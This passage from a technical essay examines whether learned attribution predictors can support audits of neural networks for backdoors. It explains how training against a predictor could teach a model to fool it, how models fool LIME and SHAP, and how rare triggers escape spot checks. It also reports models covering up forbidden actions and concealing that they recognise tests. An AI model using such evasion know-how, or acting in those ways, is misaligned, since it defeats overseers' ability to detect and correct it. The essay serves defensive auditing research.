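where q is the probability that a component is present. With 5% of components ablated, the right side is about 4.6δ, however many components there are. An attacker can therefore move the reference scores far only by changing the output of some ablated network substantially. That could still be easy, because an input that leaves the intact network's answer unchanged may have a large effect once some components are missing.

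Neither bound covers a trained predictor. Its scores are not weighted sums of the model's outputs, so a small L or δ guarantees nothing about them. If L_θ is the fastest rate at which the predictor's scores can change with the input, its error on the altered input satisfies

‖w_θ(x′) − w\*(x′)‖ ≤ ‖w_θ(x) − w\*(x)‖ + L_θ × ‖x − x′‖ + δ / √(q(1 − q))

Researchers can estimate the predictor's error on the original input by running the per-input method on that input. But L_θ depends on how the predictor behaves between its training inputs, which a low average error doesn't restrict. Making the predictor respond more smoothly would lower L_θ, at the risk of missing small triggers.

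Lin and colleagues also bound the effect of changing the model. For the same methods, the scores for two models differ by at most 2√d times the largest difference between the models' outputs. Compressing a model slightly should therefore leave its true scores nearly the same. A predictor that reads only the input gives the same scores for both models, so its error can grow by at most the change in the true scores, which can be large after substantial retraining.

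### Models trained to look good to the predictor

Developers could cause this kind of failure without meaning to. Suppose they penalise a model during training whenever the predictor gives a high score to components they associate with deception. Training can reduce the penalty by making the model stop using those components, or by changing its activations so that the predictor's scores fall while the components keep their effect. The penalty does not favour either change, and if the predictor is a neural network with fixed parameters, gradient descent can find the second as directly as the first.

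Per-input methods can be fooled in a similar way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a model that discriminates on real data but gets harmless-looking explanations from LIME and KernelSHAP. Both methods test the model on inputs with features replaced, and many of those inputs look unlike real data, so the model can behave differently on them than on real inputs.

Lin and colleagues show that two models that agree on all realistic inputs can still give different outputs when some features are removed. The difference can be as large as 2B(1 − Q), where outputs lie between −B and B and Q is the fraction of altered inputs that are realistic. If B is 1 and only a tenth of the altered inputs are realistic, the outputs can differ by 1.8 out of a possible 2, so the explanation places almost no constraint on what the model does with real data. Choosing replacements that fit the visible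 features removes this difference in theory, but it makes the scores less robust to changes in the input.

Ablation has a similar weakness, since it also puts the network into states that ordinary use doesn't reach. A model could in principle learn to respond to missing components in a way that hides their normal role. Training could therefore make even the reference attribution misleading, although this would be much harder to do, because the penalty would require thousands of ablations per input instead of a single pass through a predictor.

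None of this has yet been shown experimentally for component predictors. In related experiments by Bersia and Gaintseva, models learned to keep a secret word out of their text, but their training did not reward them for hiding it from an oracle, as a penalty on predicted scores would.

### What a certificate can guarantee

Testing can find inputs that fool a method but can't show that none remain. Formal verification can show this for a region of inputs, by calculating limits on a network's output over the whole region. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use it to find circuits whose outputs are guaranteed to stay close to the full network's. They place a copy of the candidate circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to prove the guarantee. They start with the whole network and remove a component only if the proof still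 succeeds without it.

In the main experiment, each circuit's score for the correct class had to stay within a fixed tolerance of the network's, both on three pictures of the same class and on every picture within a small distance of any of them. Removing a component meant setting it to zero. The table compares these circuits with ones that the same search found by checking only the three pictures. For TaxiNet, a small network that guides an aircraft along a runway, the tolerance applies to its single numerical output.

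| Network | Components | Average circuit size, three pictures only | Average circuit size, certified | Uncertified circuits that held throughout the region | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

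Most of the uncertified circuits matched the network on the pictures used to find them but failed somewhere in the region. Adding a few components usually fixed this. The guarantee is still limited. A certified circuit can differ noticeably from the network, because the tolerance was 2 logits for CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 5 for traffic signs. When Hadad and colleagues made the MNIST region five times wider, the certified circuits grew to about 29 neurons, nearly the whole network.

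They also certified circuits against changes in the values that replace the removed components. The circuit had to stay accurate for every combination of activations that those components could produce on inputs from a given region. Circuits found by setting components to zero or to their averages passed this test 33% to 63% of the time. The certification addresses the dependence on one arbitrary replacement value, at least for small networks. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, and the CIFAR-10 network has about a thirtieth as many filters as the ResNet-18 that Shah and colleagues studied.

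*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses much larger models, including ResNet-101 and GPT-2, but its guarantee covers changes to the examples used to find a circuit instead. The method repeats the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components that nearly every search selects. In the default setting for images, it guarantees with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one example won't change which components it certifies. This would help if an attacker had added a misleading picture to an auditor's examples, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit is accurate on a particular input.

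On ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that image classifiers tend to get wrong, the certified circuits were 94% accurate and the full network only 7%. Each circuit was tested only on pictures of its own class, so removing the evidence for other classes could raise its accuracy. Either way, a circuit that correctly classifies a picture the network misclassifies doesn't explain the network's mistake.

Ladner and Althoff come closest to certifying a trained predictor. For a single layer of a language model, they calculate a guaranteed limit on the difference between the real computation and its learned replacement, over a region built from the activations of altered sentences. The limits were much looser in the second half of GPT-2 than in early layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so the verifier's conservative estimates weren't the only reason. Training the autoencoder for layer 6 with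 verification in mind lowered the limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay among the top 20. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the fragility of GPT-2 itself.

They also point out that stable features prove little on their own, since a replacement that reported the same safe features for every text would be perfectly stable. So would an attribution predictor that gave every input the average scores w̄. A useful certificate would have to limit the distance between w_θ and w\*. But w\* depends on a huge number of ablated networks, whereas Hadad and colleagues compare the full network with one circuit at a time. Ladner and Althoff can't yet extend their guarantee from single layers to a whole model. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the region they verified was about five times too small to contain everything the preceding layer might produce.

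## Whether an audit can rely on predicted attributions

No certificate yet covers an attribution predictor's scores, so an auditor needs some other reason to trust them. The case against trusting them has four premises:

1. Audits matter most on unusual inputs.
2. Training doesn't control the predictor's error on those inputs.
3. The predictor's output doesn't reveal how wrong it is.
4. Checking a prediction means redoing the computation that the predictor replaces.

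If all four premises hold, the predictor saves an auditor no work. Wherever its scores matter, the auditor has to check them by running the per-input method, which produces the needed scores anyway. The last premise is the weakest, because checking a list of scores takes far fewer runs than computing one.

### Inputs that the auditor already has

An audit for backdoors and other hidden behaviours has to cover unusual inputs, because these behaviours appear only there. The best objection is that an auditor who already has the unusual input can compute its scores directly instead of predicting them. After an incident, investigators usually know which input the model was processing when it misbehaved. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need for such investigations at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, following incidents that include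 attacks on real people's systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

COAR needs 100,000 runs of the ImageNet ResNet-50 for one picture, which is a modest amount of computation for explaining one serious failure. Shah and colleagues used it on a picture of a ballpoint pen that the network had classified as a keyboard. They found that removing three of the network's 22,720 filters corrected the answer without changing the average margin on other pictures.

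A predictor would be more useful at an earlier stage, when an auditor has a million inputs and doesn't know which deserve attention. The auditor still has to find the unusual inputs at that stage, so the premise holds for most of the work a predictor could save.

The premise about training is harder to dispute. The e/p bound describes a worst case, and a predictor can do much better, as AT2 did on new kinds of text. An auditor who discovers a new kind of input can also label some examples and retrain, which may not take much data. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores after training on 0.8% of the features, or 1,024 per layer. A rare kind of input may not supply that many examples, though, and the auditor can't label a kind of input that nobody has thought of. The predictor may be accurate on such inputs, but the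 auditor can't infer that from its low training error.

### Estimating the error of a prediction

Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, tested two ways to identify bad predictions of Shapley values for input features. One method trains the same predictor 20 times from different random starting points and measures how much the scores vary. The other trains a second network to estimate the squared difference between the predictor's scores and a noisy per-input estimate. The table compares the average squared error over all test inputs with the average over the half with the lowest estimated error.

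| Task | Features scored | Error, all inputs | Error, most reliable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 12 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Popularity of news articles | 58 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | tokens of the text | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxicity of short texts | tokens of the text | 0.032 | 0.007 |

The gain is large for two tasks and small for the news articles. On the two text tasks, the second network's ranking of the inputs was almost as good as one based on the true errors. So an auditor can learn something about a prediction's error without checking the prediction, at least when new inputs resemble the training inputs. All the test inputs came from the same datasets as the training inputs.

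Both methods can miss errors on unusual inputs. Retraining from different starting points exposes errors that depend on the starting point, but not errors that every copy shares. In the earlier trigger example, copies that can't detect the trigger would all output roughly (2, 1, 0) and agree closely. Biased labels also make every copy learn the same wrong scores, and an attacker could choose an input on which the copies agree. A second network that reads the same information as the predictor has to give the same estimated error with and without the trigger if that information doesn't change.

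For component scores, noise in the per-input estimates would also make the second network hard to train. The squared difference it learns from is, on average, the predictor's true squared error plus the variance of the per-input estimate. With 1,000 runs per picture on the ResNet-50, that variance is at least 23 times the squared size of the scores. If the predictor's squared error were a tenth of the squared size of the scores, the variance would be at least 230 times the error, and the second network would mostly learn which pictures have noisy labels.

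Some learned explainers have a built-in measure of error. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Anyone can compute the rebuilding error for a new input without labels. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the two copies could in principle learn wording that carries the information and still misleads a human reader, much as L2X's selector encoded digits in pixel positions.

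### Checking a list of scores

An auditor can measure the error directly by comparing predicted and actual margins on new random ablations for the input in question, as Shah and colleagues did to test COAR. This works whatever caused the error, and 100 ablations are often enough.

If the true correlation is ρ and the check uses n runs, the standard error of the result is approximately

(1 − ρ²) / √(n − 1)

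provided that the predicted and actual margins are roughly normally distributed. With ρ = 0.65 and n = 100, this is 0.058. The check can therefore easily tell scores as good as COAR's from scores that do no better than leave-one-out, whose correlation of 0.34 is more than five standard errors lower. COAR used a thousand times as many runs to fit the scores for one picture.

The check takes so few runs because it estimates a single number, while COAR estimates 22,720. The number of runs it needs doesn't depend on the number of components, so the saving grows as the number of components increases. The check saves nothing for a predictor that outputs only the result of one patch, as Li and colleagues' explainers do.

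The ablated runs don't depend on the scores under test, so the same 100 runs can evaluate several lists. An auditor could compare the predictor, attribution patching and the average scores w̄ to see which is most accurate on that input.

A low correlation may come from the approximation gap rather than the predictor, but the auditor shouldn't rely on the scores in either case. Correlation also ignores scale, so it would miss scores that are all double the correct values, but the squared error from the same runs would reveal the problem.

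Small errors are much harder to detect. A predictor that lost a tenth of the explained variance would have a correlation of about 0.62 instead of 0.65, and detecting the difference at two standard errors would take about 1,200 runs. If the predictor's only mistake were to give a score of zero to one component that accounts for 1% of the explained variance, the correlation would fall from 0.650 to 0.647, and detecting that would take about 126,000 runs, more than COAR used. Both figures assume the auditor knows that the best possible scores would reach a correlation of 0.65 on this input, but in practice that maximum varies between inputs.

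A component with a small average effect can still matter, as backup heads do. If each run ablates a random 5% of components, there is a 99% chance that 100 runs will never ablate a given set of three together. An auditor who suspects a particular component can test it by running each random set twice, with and without that component. This cancels most of the noise from the other components, and 100 pairs take 200 runs. Testing all 22,720 components this way would take 4.5 million runs, 45 times as many as COAR uses.

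### Improving a prediction that fails the check

When a prediction fails the check, the auditor can discard it and run COAR from scratch, or use it as a starting point. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, developed a method of the second kind for variational autoencoders. For an input x, it works like this:

1. The encoder predicts λ₀, the means and variances of the approximate posterior.
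2. The method improves the prediction K times by gradient ascent on this one input: λ_k+1 = λ_k + α × (the gradient of the ELBO at λ_k), where α is the step size.
3. The final λ_K replaces the encoder's prediction.

During training, gradients pass back through all K steps, so the encoder learns to produce starting points from which those steps reach a good result. Kim and colleagues had to limit the size of the gradients because otherwise the model relied too heavily on the later steps and the encoder's own predictions became poor. Poor predictions would be a serious drawback for an auditor who refines only a few of them and uses the rest as they are.

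Their most relevant experiment used synthetic sequences from a known generator that stayed fixed, just as the network under study stays fixed during attribution. The table lists upper bounds on the negative log-probability of the data, where lower is better.

| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 21.77 |
| 20 steps from a random start | 22.33 |
| Encoder followed by 20 steps | 20.13 |
| Estimated true value | 19.63 |

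Refinement removed about three quarters of the encoder's excess over the true value. Taking 20 refinement steps from the prediction also worked much better than taking 20 from a random start. Khadka's retrained policy similarly benefited from a learned starting point, finding smaller circuits than policies trained from scratch.

The experiments on real text and images are harder to interpret because the generator trained along with the encoder. On handwritten characters, ten search steps from the encoder's prediction gave a bound of 90.20, slightly better than the 90.27 from 80 steps without an encoder. On text, much of the improvement came from a better generator. Refined training lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to 60.4. When Kim and colleagues instead added 40 steps of per-input search to an ordinary autoencoder at test time, its perplexity fell only from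 62.7 to 62.3. Running more steps at test time than in training did not help further.

An auditor could similarly start from the predicted component scores, measure their errors on new ablated runs of the input, and adjust them. No published work appears to test this. It would probably be less efficient than in autoencoders, where each step gives a gradient for every number in the answer, at most 64 in these experiments. An ablated run gives the auditor only one margin to use in correcting 22,720 scores.

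A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let A be the squared error of the predicted scores, and let N be the variance of an unbiased set of scores obtained by adding a correction from new runs. The best weighted average of the predicted and corrected scores has a squared error of

A × N / (A + N)

Suppose that, on the ResNet-50, additive scores can explain 42% of the variance in the margin and A is a tenth of the squared size of the reference scores. With 1,000 new runs, N is about 34 times that squared size, and the best average lowers the error by 0.3%. With 100,000 runs, the best average lowers the error by about 23%. Improving all the scores at once therefore takes about as many runs as COAR does.

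Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this kind of average for input features, with weights that depend on the estimated error. Averaging improved the explanations even when the per-input estimates were less accurate than the predictions. Replacing the predictions with the estimates in those cases made the explanations worse. But they had far fewer scores to correct than there would be with a component predictor.

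Large errors in a few components should be easier to correct. If one component accounts for at least 2.4% of the margin variation that the predicted scores leave unexplained, 1,000 runs would put its correction about five standard errors from zero, which chance alone would rarely produce among 22,720 components. A trigger that makes one component dominate the output would cause this kind of error, so refinement could help most where the prediction is worst. The auditor would still have to select the triggered input for checking.

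### Random spot checks

Running 100 ablations on each of a million inputs would take 100 million runs, so an auditor would normally check a random sample. If a fraction p of inputs fail the check, the probability that n random inputs include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this probability is below 5% once n reaches 2,995. An auditor who checks 2,995 random inputs and finds no failures can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. With 100 ablations per input, this takes 299,500 runs, about as many as COAR needs for three pictures. If the sample contains one failure, it must include about 4,740 inputs to support the same conclusion.

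This calculation assumes that the check detects every failure. Suppose the auditor wants to find inputs with a true correlation of 0.3 or less and counts any measured correlation below 0.4 as a failure. An input with a true correlation of exactly 0.3 would pass about 13% of the time by chance. If the check detects only 87% of failures, 2,995 clean results put the failure rate below 1 in 870 instead of 1 in 1,000. The check would wrongly fail only about one in 3,700 inputs with a true correlation of 0.65, and repeating it on those inputs with more runs would correct the error.

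The guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the auditor drew the sample. If a trigger appears in one input out of a million, a random sample of 2,995 inputs has only a 0.3% chance of including it. A predictor could therefore be wrong about every input with the trigger and still almost certainly pass. The failure rate on ordinary inputs gives no guarantee for inputs that an attacker chooses.

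An auditor can get a separate guarantee for a known group by checking 2,995 inputs from that group. It's also worth running extra checks on suspicious inputs, such as those on which retrained copies of the predictor disagree. These inputs aren't a random sample, so they shouldn't count towards the 2,995.

### Triage and final evidence

Errors in the predicted scores do more harm when the auditor uses the scores as the final evidence for a conclusion than when the auditor uses them to choose which inputs to examine with a slower method.

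Predicted attributions can be very useful to an auditor even when they miss half of the faulty inputs. Suppose that 1,000 inputs out of a million involve a hidden fault, and the auditor uses predicted scores to flag 10,000 inputs, including 500 of the faulty ones. Running COAR on 100 of the flagged inputs would find about five of the faulty ones. Running it on 100 random inputs would probably find none, since the expected number is 0.1. The 100 attributions take 10 million runs of the model, compared with 100 billion for the whole million.

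The same predictor would be dangerous as final evidence, because an auditor who treated every unflagged input as safe would overlook 500 faulty ones. COAR can correct false alarms among the flagged inputs, but nobody runs it on the others, so only random spot checks could reveal what the predictor missed. Attribution patching could also do the triage, with about three million passes for the million inputs. A predictor would have to find more of the faults than attribution patching does to be worth training.

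Li and colleagues also write that, in high-stakes cases, such explanations "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques". They expect that more accurate self-descriptions could lead people to trust a model more than they should, or to build oversight that depends too much on those descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed a procedure of this kind when they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They used descriptions of the model's activations to find cases in which it appeared to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so. They then corroborated the findings with independent methods, such as other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and those with access to such descriptions did better than the baselines. These results support the two-stage procedure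 more than they support attribution predictors, because the descriptions concern what an activation contains, not which components produced the output.

Learned explainers could also help monitor models during training and everyday use. Lindsey argues that it is increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider such monitors reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. There is some pressure to rely on them anyway, because the usual alternative, reading a model's written reasoning, may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that misses some cases can still be worth running alongside other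 safeguards, as long as nobody relaxes those safeguards because of it.
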